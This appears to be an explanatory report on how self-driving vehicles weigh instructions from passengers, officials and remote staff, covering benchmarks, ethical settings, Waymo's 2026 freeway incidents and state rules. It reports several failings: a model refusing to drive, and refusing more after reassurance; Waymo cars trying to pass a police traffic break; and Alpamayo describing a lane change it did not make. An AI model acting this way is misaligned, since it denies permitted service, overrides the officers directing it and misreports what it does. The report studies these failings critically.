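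Another precaution is to ask the passenger to confirm each request. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a taxi in which a language model restates every request as "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", and waits for the passenger to confirm it. This catches misunderstandings, but it doesn't show whether the request is safe. A passenger who confirms "drive faster" may still not know whether someone is behind a parked van. Asking for confirmation also delays the response when the passenger wants the car to stop urgently.

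### Whether instructions change the driving at all

A car that ignores its passengers will never carry out a dangerous request, so researchers first need to know whether instructions affect its driving. You, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Language2Drive*, test this by running the same scene with two opposite instructions:

1. They choose a scene in which both instructions are safe, legal and possible, such as a junction where the car can turn left or go straight on.
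2. They run the scene in a simulator with the instruction to turn left.
3. They reset the map, traffic, sensor inputs and random seed to the same starting state, and run the scene again with the instruction to go straight on.
4. Software checks each path against a written criterion. The left-turn run succeeds only if the car enters the left-hand exit, safely and in time.
5. The pair succeeds only if both runs do.

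This is a closed-loop test, so the car's actions change what happens next. Many older tests only compare a model's output with a fixed recording.

The researchers report one score for single instructions and another for pairs. Let *a* be 1 if the left-turn run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *b* be the same for going straight. The single score is 100 × (*a* + *b*)/2 and the paired score is 100 × *a* × *b*, each averaged over all pairs. A car that always turns left has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so it scores 50 on single instructions and 0 on pairs.

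No car that ignores instructions can do better. Such a car starts from the same state with the same inputs in both runs, so it drives the same path, which cannot both turn left and go straight on. The proof assumes that any random choices inside the software come out the same in both runs. A car that ignored the instructions and picked one of the two directions at random each time would complete both instructions in a quarter of the pairs (½ × ½).

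You et al. tested six driving models on 64 pairs, with three wordings of each instruction. Their scores correspond to 118 successes in 2,304 runs. They report that 93.2% of the successful runs (110) had no successful counterpart.

The 93.2% figure is weaker evidence about language than it looks, because the models failed in nearly all their runs. If a model succeeds in 8% of its runs and the successes are random, about 92% of those successes will lack a successful counterpart, even if the model fully accounts for every instruction. The same calculation for all six models gives about 91%, close to the reported figure.

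The result also depends on what counts as success. The paired score of SimLingo, a research model, rises from 1 to 36 under looser criteria, which tolerate, for example, a car that parks at the wrong angle. But these criteria do not always require the car to avoid carrying out the opposite instruction, so some of those pairs may not be real successes.

Measuring how much the car's path changes gives better evidence. In 30 pairs of tasks with opposite instructions, set in reconstructions of real roads, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road, and scored 97 out of 100 for progress along the route. But it completed none of the pairs. Opposite instructions typically changed its path by only 15 centimetres, and its speed by about 0.2 km/h in the tasks about speed. In another test, Alpamayo was told to stay behind a slow truck but overtook it. A passenger in such a car would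 be fairly safe but have little influence over how it drove.

The models did even worse on instructions with several parts. In the runs that tested these tasks, no model ever visited two places in the right order or parked in a named alternative space if the first was occupied.

### Six requests the car should not obey

You et al. also wrote six cases in which obeying the passenger literally would be unsafe, illegal or impossible. In two, the passenger asks the car to park in an occupied bay. In the other four, the passenger asks it to overtake immediately when that is unsafe, follow another car with a gap of less than a second, drive at 50 km/h or more despite a lower limit, or cut in dangerously. The right response is a safe fallback in two cases, a refusal in two, and a limited version of what the passenger wanted in two.

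The six models drove safely in only seven of 36 runs, but they did what the passenger had asked in only three of the 36. SimLingo never obeyed a dangerous request, yet none of its six runs was safe. Most of the danger therefore came from bad driving rather than obedience, which counting refusals alone would not have shown.

Only three runs fully met the criteria, and all three were refusals. None of the 24 runs that called for a fallback or a limited version succeeded. The difference matters a lot to passengers, because a car that refuses to enter an occupied bay avoids a crash but leaves the passenger still needing a place to get out.

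Six cases are too few to rank the models. No case is paired with a similar one in which the instruction is harmless, so the cases cannot show whether a car refuses too often. The models also had no way to explain their decisions to the passenger.

### Testing obedience and refusal together

Xie and colleagues tested models with both safe and unsafe instructions, because a model that ignores every instruction would do well on the unsafe ones alone, as would a model that follows every instruction on the safe ones. On 210 simulated routes, they removed all traffic and turned every light green, so the car should always obey. On another 150 routes, the car receives an unsafe instruction just as a hazard appears, such as a pedestrian stepping out.

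SimLingo shows why both are necessary. It carried out none of the spoken instructions to change lanes on the empty roads, although its makers had reported an 83% success rate when they compared its output with recordings. When Xie and colleagues switched it to a mode that puts instructions first, the share of safe instructions it followed rose only from 52% to 56%, while its collisions under unsafe instructions rose from 66 to 166.

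More training data can also hide the problem from a company that tests only with unsafe instructions. When the team gave a basic version of their own model five times as much data, its driving score under unsafe instructions rose from 71 to 79, but the share of safe instructions it followed fell from 65% to 55%.

Other models also refuse too often. *DrivingBench* (2026) asked general-purpose models to drive a Toyota Corolla. One model at first declined to command a physical car, and reassurance only made it refuse more often.

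The team's own system, SafeDriveVLA, chooses one of three compliance modes before it chooses how to move. In *strict* mode, the car carries out the instruction at once. In *cautious* mode, it follows the instruction while giving way to hazards, and in *fallback* mode, it overrides the instruction.

To teach the network these modes, the researchers labelled each moment of recorded driving by what the driver, an automated expert in the simulator, did over the next 2.5 seconds. When the instruction is to follow the road, holding a speed above 6 m/s (22 km/h) counts as strict, standing still or braking hard in a straight line counts as fallback, and most other behaviour counts as cautious. These labels are rough, since a car waiting at a red light gets the label "fallback" although nothing is wrong with the instruction.

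The network also receives a prediction of what would happen if the car followed the instruction exactly. For each of six basic manoeuvres, such as a left turn or a lane change to the right, the researchers averaged recorded trajectories into one typical 2.5-second movement. When the passenger says "change to the left lane", a second network predicts how the scene would develop if the car made that movement immediately. The driving network uses this prediction to choose a mode, then generates the actual movement. Earlier systems usually predicted the results of an expert's actions or the car's existing plan, which gives less information about whether the request itself is dangerous.

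Collisions under unsafe instructions fell from 60, for the best version of SimLingo, to 38. Xie and colleagues also tested their network with the parts removed, which shows where the improvement came from:

| Version | Collisions, unsafe instructions | Traffic violations, unsafe instructions | Safe instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, set to put safety first | 60 | 61 | 56% |
| New network without modes or prediction | 46 | 47 | 55% |
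| With modes | 40 | 10 | 60% |
| With modes and prediction | 38 | 9 | 83% |

Of the 22 collisions avoided, 14 disappeared when the team replaced SimLingo with the new basic network, before adding either of its main ideas. The modes mostly prevented traffic violations. The prediction hardly changed safety, but it made the car follow instructions far more often, because the car could check that a lane change was harmless and so needed to refuse less often. Even so, 38 collisions on 150 routes would be unacceptable on a real road.

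The system is worst at predicting requests about speed, such as the late passenger's request to hurry. The typical movements don't include the speed that the passenger wants, so the system treats "go at 15 m/s" as an instruction to follow the road in the ordinary way. On empty roads, its speed was off by an average of 4.3 m/s (15 km/h), compared with 1.7 m/s for the safety-first SimLingo.

### Checking the words, then the road

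*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) divides the judgement into two steps. It uses Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for the answers to fixed questions rather than writing text. When the passenger speaks, one question is whether the command explicitly asks the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law. The car refuses if the probability of a yes is 80% or more, and holds the command for clarification if it is between 20% and 80%. Otherwise it goes ahead, unless the remark has nothing to do with driving.

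The researchers tested this on 138 commands in English and Chinese. Jev blocked (refused or held for clarification) all 23 unsafe commands, such as requests to tailgate or run a red light, and none of the 105 safe ones. The other ten were borderline, with no agreed answer. Jev held 30% of those for clarification and refused none, while a GPT model refused 37% of them and also blocked 4% of the safe commands.

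Jev could catch all 23 unsafe commands in the test and still miss many in use. If it missed 12% of unsafe commands, it would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 23 (0.88 multiplied by itself 23 times). If it wrongly blocked nearly 3% of safe commands, it would have about the same chance of letting all 105 through. For a taxi fleet that receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them unsafe, the test results are consistent with Jev missing 12 unsafe requests and blocking about 2,800 safe ones every day. Even these limits assume that the 138 commands resemble what real passengers say, which nobody can know until passengers have used the system.

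The instruction "Move to the left lane" passes the first step because nothing in its wording is unsafe. The second step checks the road. Every half second, a small language model predicts where nearby vehicles will be over the next two seconds for each of five possible actions, such as changing lanes or slowing down. Ordinary code turns the predictions into short warnings, and Jev chooses an action.

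In one case that Qu and colleagues replayed from recorded motorway traffic, a passenger asked to move left while another car was approaching in that lane at 18 m/s. Without the predictions, the self-driving car changed lanes at once and crashed within a second. With them, it waited 1.5 seconds and then moved over, which is how "carry out when safe" should work.

In a simulated motorway merge, a language model's predictions cut collisions from 26% to 2.4% of runs. A much simpler method, which assumes that every other car keeps its current speed and direction, did almost as well at 2.8%. The language model was better at obeying requests to stop. The simple method assumed that the car behind would not brake, so it treated slowing down as dangerous and made passengers wait longer.

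A 2.4% collision rate in runs of ten seconds or less is still far worse than ordinary driving. The system also received the exact positions of other vehicles, which a real car has to work out from its sensors, and nobody has tested it on a road. Jev was instructed, but not forced, to avoid predicted collisions, and it did so in 98.7% of decisions that offered a safe option. The researchers say a hard block would be easy to add, and a real vehicle should have one.

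### How much the wording matters

The same request can produce different driving depending on how a passenger phrases it. In *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning*, Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026) gave a driving model instructions that annotators had written for 849 recorded street scenes by imagining what they would tell a taxi driver. The researchers left out about twenty scenes in which the model's path went wildly wrong, and compared the remaining paths with the human driver's. Compared with giving no instruction, the best wording for each scene brought the model's path 5% closer to the human path, while the worst wording took it 8% further away.

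Instructions of four words or fewer made the path about 11% less accurate, while those of nine or more words made it slightly more accurate. The language model was small and is now old, so newer ones may handle short instructions better. But frightened people shout short phrases, so developers should test these separately.

Instructions did help in the scenes where the model's planning went wildly wrong. In many of them, the car should have stayed still, and a passenger's remark about the red light kept the model from planning a path across the junction. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, likewise find that passengers' instructions prevent rare but severe planning failures. They also note that a request such as "stop here by the person" can have several reasonable meanings.

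Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues told the model to put the passenger's instruction first unless it was unsafe, and in that case to explain briefly and choose the safest alternative. The rule is sensible, but their experiment could not test how the model handles unsafe instructions, because the instructions described what a human driver had already done.

### Robots that judge instructions

Robots in homes and factories need a similar rule for different hazards. "Put the bottle in the cupboard" is harmless if the bottle holds water, but not if it holds bleach and the cupboard is for food. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell such cases apart. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and gives an instruction. The model judges whether the instruction is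 desirable in that situation, and the researchers compare its answer with people's. A model that rejected every instruction would get the desirable ones wrong, so the benchmark can detect too much refusal as well as too little.

The researchers also test whether a model's answers improve when it receives a "constitution", a written set of rules for robots, and whether specific rules work better than general ones. The paper prints Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which are very general. The second law requires a robot to obey people unless that would conflict with the first, which forbids it to injure a human being or let one come to harm.

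Asimov's order of priority is close to the rule that Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues gave their driving model, but it doesn't work when harm is only possible. Every car journey has some small chance of injuring someone, so a car that followed the first law literally would never drive anywhere. A vehicle needs a threshold for how much risk justifies refusing an instruction, and the words "harm" and "unsafe" don't specify one.

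ASIMOV tests a model's judgement, while Language2Drive and SafeDriveVLA also test how the vehicle moves. Xie and colleagues argue that a correct answer does not establish safe execution, and You and colleagues observed a mismatch between what a model described and how it moved. When instructed to keep its current lane, Alpamayo 1.5 described a lane change but stayed in its lane. A kitchen robot could make the opposite mistake by calling an instruction undesirable and carrying it out anyway, so a robot that passes ASIMOV still needs a physical test.

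### Settings that apply to every journey

Passengers can also give standing instructions, which apply until the passenger changes them. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a knob that would let the passenger decide in advance how the car should act when somebody is bound to be harmed. The "altruistic" setting puts other people's lives first, "egoistic" puts the passenger's first, and "impartial" counts them equally.

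In a more detailed version, the passenger uses the knob to give their own life a weight between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and takes the action with the lower result. For example, the passenger might choose 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a pedestrian. If swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and going straight on has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of death were 70%, going straight on would score 0.28 and the car would hit the pedestrian, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

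Settings that strongly favor the passenger are hard to defend. With a weight of 0.95, the passenger's life counts 19 times as much as the pedestrian's. The car would kill the pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 10% risk of death, because 0.95 × 0.10 is more than 0.05 × 1. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and want legislators or courts to limit how selfish the settings can be. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

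Their main argument for the knob is legal. In many countries the law may excuse a driver who kills someone to save their own life, but a car's programmer is in no danger and may not have that defence. Letting the passenger choose would restore the defence. It would also take the decision away from manufacturers, who have a commercial reason to favour their customers.

The philosophers Gogoll and Müller want the state to make every car follow one principle: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They argue, in a passage quoted in Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, that letting people choose their own settings creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all of them make it. In an invented example, each person's yearly risk of dying on the road is 4 in a million if all cars are impartial and 6 in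 a million if all are selfish. Someone who switches to a selfish setting while everyone else stays impartial lowers their own risk from 4 to 3, and switching back alone once all cars are selfish raises it from 6 to 7. The selfish setting lowers a person's own risk by 1 whatever other people do, so everybody chooses it and everybody's risk goes up from 4 to 6.

The argument depends on the numbers having this pattern. If selfish settings protected passengers only slightly, or seldom made a difference, few people would bother to choose them. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues support one part of the argument, since respondents praised cars that would sacrifice them but preferred to buy cars that would not.

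Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. Personal settings would mostly be selfish and would use other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival. A mandatory setting would take away the passenger's moral choice and sacrifice some people for others. It could also spread fear, much as people would avoid hospitals if doctors were allowed to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. The comparison is not close, because the healthy patient is in no danger until the doctor acts, while everyone on a road already faces some risk that the setting might reduce.

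Bracanović proposes a car with no rule for choosing between lives. But always braking in the lane is also a mandatory setting, even though it doesn't compare lives. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* takes a middle position. Drawing on research into how the way options are presented affects people's choices, it argues that the law should at least mandate the default settings.

Driving-style profiles that are already on sale raise these problems. Tesla's five speed profiles, for example, are standing instructions about how to weigh saving time against other considerations. They affect driving on every street, whereas an ethical knob would matter only in rare emergencies.

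Suppose a "hurry" profile raises the speed past the parked van from 30 to 40 km/h, and the child steps out 12 metres ahead. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is realistic for a dry road, it stops after about 9 metres from 30 km/h. From 40 km/h it needs about 14 metres, so it hits the child at roughly 21 km/h. The faster profile saves nine seconds on a street 300 metres long.

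Gogoll and Müller's argument for a common rule is stronger here than in dilemma cases, because the person who picks the profile saves all nine seconds while most of the added danger falls on the child, who has no say. A manufacturer can let passengers choose gentler acceleration, a quieter route or a larger gap to the car in front, since these choices don't usually make anyone else less safe. It should not let a profile make the car go faster where someone could step into the road.

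### When the passenger says it is an emergency

Now suppose that the passenger on the way to the station feels a crushing pain in the chest and says, "Hospital, as fast as you can." The request contains two instructions. The car can change the destination immediately, because that harms nobody else. Saving nine seconds may matter far more to this passenger than to someone catching a train, but going faster would put the child behind the van in the same danger in either case.

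There is little evidence about how driving models respond when a passenger gives a good reason for an unsafe request. None of the six unsafe requests in Language2Drive comes with one, and Jev's first question is whether a command would break a traffic law, not why the passenger wants it to. A system like Jev would probably refuse "run the red light, I'm having a heart attack" for the same reason it refuses any other request to run a red light.

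Some human drivers in that position could rely on the defence of necessity. According to Contissa and colleagues, this defence usually requires that the danger is serious, present, not the person's own doing and not avoidable in another way, and that the response is proportionate. A heart attack is serious and present. But calling an ambulance may be another way to avoid the danger, and putting a child at risk of death for nine seconds is hard to call proportionate.

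The car also has no reliable way to check the claim. If saying "medical emergency" made the car drive faster, passengers who were merely late would soon learn to say it. Asking for proof would not help, because a person who is really ill may be unable to answer. A better design acts on the claim without proof, but only in ways that do little harm if the claim is false. The car can cancel other stops, take the quickest route within its normal limits, call the emergency services and connect the passenger to a person.

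That person may decide that the car should not drive to the hospital. A patient whose heart has stopped needs treatment within minutes, and pulling over to meet an ambulance crew may be quicker than crossing the city. This is a medical decision, and neither the passenger nor the planner is well placed to make it. Even a medical emergency should justify very little extra danger to other people from an ordinary car, partly because, unlike an ambulance, it has no siren to warn those in its way.

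## Obeying police, emergency crews and remote staff

Police officers, firefighters and roadworkers also give self-driving vehicles instructions, as do the operator's remote staff, who advise or direct a vehicle when its software sends a request for help. These instructions can conflict with one another, with traffic lights or with what the passenger wants, so the vehicle needs rules for which takes priority. It also has to recognise when someone is giving it an instruction, and vehicles failed to do so in several of the worst incidents of 2026.

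### An order of authority

A sensible order of priority puts the law first, then an officer or firefighter on the scene, then remote staff, the operator's policy and finally the passenger. The law comes first partly because it gives the officer authority. Traffic codes generally require drivers to obey an officer directing traffic, even if the light is red.

The officer ranks above remote staff because the officer can see the whole scene and may know about hazards that no camera shows, such as a gas leak. California's vehicle code, as published by FindLaw, puts this ranking into law by requiring that remote staff be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Remote staff rank above the operator's policy because they can see the particular situation, while the policy's writer had typical cases in mind.

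Applying the priority order mechanically can still cause serious harm. Suppose an officer waves the car through a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. Because the officer outranks the light, the car goes and hits the pedestrian. But the officer has only suspended the red light and still expects drivers to look where they are going. The car therefore has to avoid hitting people when it carries out any instruction, whoever gives it.

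| Conflict | Who prevails | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| An officer waves the car through a red light while a pedestrian is crossing | The officer, over the light | Wait for the pedestrian, then go |
| Remote staff suggest a path round a fire engine, but a firefighter holds up a hand | The firefighter | Stay put and alert the staff |
| A firefighter tells the car to reverse, which the operator's policy forbids | The firefighter | Reverse slowly if nobody is behind |
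| The passenger wants to get out where an officer is clearing the lane | The officer | Move on and stop at the next safe place |
| The passenger's destination is inside an area that officials have closed | The officials | Stay outside and offer another drop-off point |

The car also has to judge whether the person waving is really an officer. Obeying a false order to stop usually delays the car by a few minutes, but obeying a false order to run a red light could kill someone. A car can therefore stop for almost anyone who signals it to, but should break a traffic rule only on good evidence, such as a uniform and a patrol car, or confirmation from remote staff. People can still abuse a policy of stopping for almost anyone. In 2023 activists immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor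 Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

Operators already put their own policies above their passengers' wishes. Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026) describes a ride in San Mateo during which teenagers allegedly drank and fired water-bead guns. The Waymo contacted the police and waited in a parking lot until they arrived. Ending such a ride is easy to justify, but operators should not lock passengers in, because a company has no police powers and people may need to get out quickly.

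### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol held back traffic on a San Francisco freeway while a crew cleared debris. Officers call this a traffic break. They slow the traffic behind their patrol cars, often by swerving between lanes, until everyone has to wait.

*A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) describes a driverless Waymo edging towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitating. Officers closed the gap, one of them by swerving into it, and the Waymo went back into line. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes a more aggressive attempt to speed past in the fast lane. In both accounts, officers physically blocked the car.

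The police outrank a passenger's schedule under any reasonable order of authority, so the car should have obeyed them. The more likely problem is that the software did not treat the swerving patrol cars as an instruction. A planner can treat slow vehicles with a gap beside them as a chance to overtake, and the weight it gives to progress favours overtaking. Barmann wonders whether Waymo's cars recognise police only when their lights are flashing. Remote staff could not have prepared the car because the patrol had not contacted Waymo.

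Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited the traffic break, but Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who based the finding of an "imminent hazard" on how the cars drove around roadworks. On 5 November, three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101.

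A passenger told ABC7 Los Angeles that on an earlier ride, in May, his car drove through the cones on the same highway and then sped up, with police following (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). Waymo stopped using freeways for about two months, updated its software and returned in the summer. In June it had reported more than a dozen such incursions to the federal government, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

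Three cars entered the same closure, which matters because cars that share software can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers mostly misread a line of cones one at a time. The cars can also receive the same warning, so an operator that notices the first car's error should be able to keep the other two out.

### How remote assistance works

Markey (2026), a US senator who questioned seven companies about their remote staff, explains that the staff generally do not steer but give guidance or approvals. A typical request might go like this:

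1. The car reaches a lane blocked by cones and a worker in an orange vest, and the software cannot tell whether the way round is open.
2. The car slows or stops and sends the staff a question, with live video from its cameras.
3. A member of staff answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The planner checks the path for obstacles, then follows or rejects it.
5. If no suggestion works, the car stays where it is until somebody comes to move it.

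California's rules call the person in this example a remote assistant, as distinct from a remote driver, who does some or all of the driving in real time. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Markey it had never used remote driving in its operations on US roads, although staff could move a stopped car in rare circumstances.

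The Verge reports that Waymo puts the connection delay at about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. A person takes much longer to understand the scene. If they need ten seconds, a car that kept its speed would travel another 139 metres. The car therefore has to slow down or stop before the answer arrives, and remote staff are too slow to help when a child steps out from behind a van.

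All seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says that a federal investigation into an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on this. Some dangerous advice is also hard for the software to recognise. A planner can reject a path that runs into a parked lorry because it can detect the lorry. But when a car asks staff whether a lane is open because it can't determine this itself, it has little basis for rejecting their answer if they wrongly say yes. Staff advice on what a scene means needs some other check, such as a second person's opinion before a car enters a closed road.

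Staffing is another weakness. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at a time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). This could be plenty on a normal day, when few cars need help at once. But if a power cut turned off a city's traffic lights and 800 cars each needed 30 seconds of help every five minutes, they would keep 80 people busy, more than Waymo's entire shift.

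During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly briefing. Waymo has since updated its software to handle dead traffic lights better.

Every company refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often its staff intervene, so it remains unclear how much the cars depend on staff in ordinary driving.

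### When stopping does harm

After a gas explosion killed people in a Dallas apartment building, an empty Waymo blocked the road as emergency crews were arriving. A deputy constable had to get in and drive it away (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

A self-driving car's planner mostly counts collisions, so it rates staying still as safe even when the car is blocking an ambulance that a patient is waiting for. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car blocks an ambulance for two minutes, one ambulance in 100 is going to someone whose heart has stopped, and each minute of delay lowers that person's chance of survival by five percentage points. Staying still then carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a death. If moving onto an empty verge at walking pace carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a minor injury, the car should move. A planner that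 gives no weight to obstruction would keep the car still whatever the numbers were.

In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), reported "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, others had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or cones. A company cannot fix all of this by making its cars more cautious, because although stopping earlier would keep a car out of a fire scene, a car that blocks a fire engine should have kept moving.

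NHTSA told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and to bring solutions to meetings by the end of the month. It promised to use its enforcement powers against developers that did not address significant safety problems, but it named no company and set no performance test or specific penalty.

Waymo responded publicly in November, after the freeway ban. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", said that those on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and voluntarily restricted its freeway service in other states too. Waymo has also cited a 95% reduction in serious crashes and an 82% reduction in crashes that cause injury, compared with human drivers. If the cars prevent that many injuries, a ban that sends passengers back to human drivers could do more harm than the blocked roads did.

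Crash figures don't measure how often a car delays an ambulance, because the delay involves no crash. Dividing incidents by miles driven is also misleading, since most miles include no emergency. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles, meets an emergency scene every 10,000 miles and mishandles 100 of them. It fails only once per 2 million miles, but at one in every 200 emergency scenes. NHTSA wrote in its letter that such scenes are "not rare or extreme" cases, but gave no count of the incidents.

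California's new rules should provide better figures. Companies must report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The report must include how long the car was there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Companies won't have to report shorter stops that end without a person taking over, even if an ambulance had to wait.

### What California and Texas require

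Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on public roads. Each car must also have a voice link that reaches remote staff within the same time. If a car has manual controls that someone on the scene can use to move it, police and firefighters must have access to them and receive training.

Officials can also declare an emergency zone by sending the company an address or a set of coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers a kilometre in that time and could reach a fire before the company has to send the order, so it still needs to recognise a fire scene for itself.

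The California DMV's public summary, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makes the zones sound stricter than this. It says that cars may not enter a zone and that violations may lead to restrictions or suspension of a permit. However, the department's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that it reworded its draft after commenters objected that the draft went further than the statute. Under the final wording, the duty is to issue the direction.

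Police can now also send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says this power starts on 1 July and companies have 72 hours to respond. If the officer believes the driving created a clear danger of injury, the company must pass the notice to the DMV within 24 hours. The notice carries no set penalty. Koopman, quoted in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, says that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens as a result of the notice.

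One possible result is a restriction on where the cars may drive. Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. Now it can limit a company's fleet size, hours or types of road. The freeway ban is one such limit, and it let Waymo keep operating on city streets.

Texas requires less. Since 28 May 2026, commercial operators have needed a state authorisation, and the public can file safety complaints online, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Operators must also give the state's public safety department a plan explaining how emergency crews should deal with their vehicles.

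According to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), the Texas motor vehicle department can act against an authorised operator only if its vehicle is driving in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. Delaying an ambulance might meet that test, but blocking a road for an hour probably would not unless someone's life was at risk. Local police can still enforce traffic law. The new requirements do not cover self-driving vehicles in personal use, although these can also block a fire engine.

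Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 of these plans from 16 companies as of February 2026. A firefighter arriving at a burning building cannot be expected to remember 18 procedures. The companies should agree on one way to stop, move and shut down a car, and regulators should require it if they don't. Federal rules could eventually help. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* mentions new safety guidance and performance standards, but the agency has only begun work on them.

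### Passengers who do not answer

Sometimes the difficulty is that nobody gives an instruction. A man riding home in a robotaxi fell asleep and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) presents his ride as one example of a wider problem.

If a passenger did not respond, a taxi driver would look round and perhaps shake their shoulder. A driverless car has to interpret the silence, which could mean that the passenger is asleep, wearing headphones or having a stroke. The order of authority does not settle what the car should do, so the operator's policy has to specify it.

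Calling an ambulance every time a passenger fails to respond at the destination takes crews away from other people who need them. Suppose this happens with 1,000 passengers a month, of whom five are ill and the rest are asleep. Calling for all of them sends out 995 unnecessary crews. If the car first raises the lights, sounds a chime and rings the passenger's phone, and this wakes 98% of the sleepers, only about 20 unnecessary calls remain, plus the five for passengers who are ill.

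Those five wait longer for help, so remote staff should look at the cabin video as soon as the passenger fails to answer, and call for help at once if they see someone slumped over or struggling to breathe. Waymo's remote staff already check whether cars are occupied, so looking in at a passenger would not extend their work much, though passengers should know that someone may look. Meanwhile, the car should wait somewhere legal and out of the way, where an ambulance can reach it.

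### A rule for exceptional scenes

A company could combine these lessons in one rule for fires, crashes, roadworks and police operations:

1. Treat a scene as exceptional on weak evidence. Flares, cones, people on the carriageway or patrol cars swerving between lanes should each be enough to rule out overtaking, even with no flashing lights.
2. List what an official may override, such as traffic lights, lane markings and one-way signs, and apply each permission only to the manoeuvre the official has signalled. A wave through one red light does not cover the next one.
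3. Never hit someone because an official, remote staff or a passenger said to go.
4. Count obstruction as a harm. Before stopping, look for a place that leaves room for a fire engine, and keep looking after stopping.
5. Set time limits. For example, a car that blocks a lane should contact remote staff within five seconds, and if nobody has answered after 30, it should move aside at walking pace if it can see a clear space.
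6. Let any police officer or firefighter stop or move the car without special knowledge, and confirm aloud that it has understood.
7. Warn the rest of the fleet as soon as one car gets into trouble.

The time limits are starting points, and a company should set them with local emergency crews. The fifth item is the riskiest, because an error in interpreting the scene might send the car into a hose or an injured person. This item should apply only when the sensors have a clear view of the whole space, and an official's signal to stay put should cancel it.

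The first item will sometimes delay passengers unnecessarily, for example when two patrol cars happen to be driving slowly side by side. An operator can measure that delay and reduce it as recognition improves. Until then, it is reasonable to delay passengers by a few minutes so that officers don't have to use their own cars as barriers.

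## Writing traffic rules and their exceptions into software

The law ranks first among a vehicle's instructions, but a planner can follow it only after an engineer has turned it into conditions that a computer can check. A rule against crossing a solid line is easy to check, while a duty to drive considerately is much harder. The two can also conflict, because a considerate driver would sometimes cross the line.

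Suppose the car taking the late passenger to the station is travelling at 36 km/h when it comes up behind a cyclist riding at 18 km/h. The road has one lane each way, and a solid centre line continues for another 1.2 kilometres. If the car squeezes past within its lane, it will leave the cyclist 80 centimetres of room. If it crosses the line, it can leave 1.5 metres. If it stays behind until the line ends, the passenger will lose two minutes.

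### A formula for a safe distance

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They interpret it as five rules:

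1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
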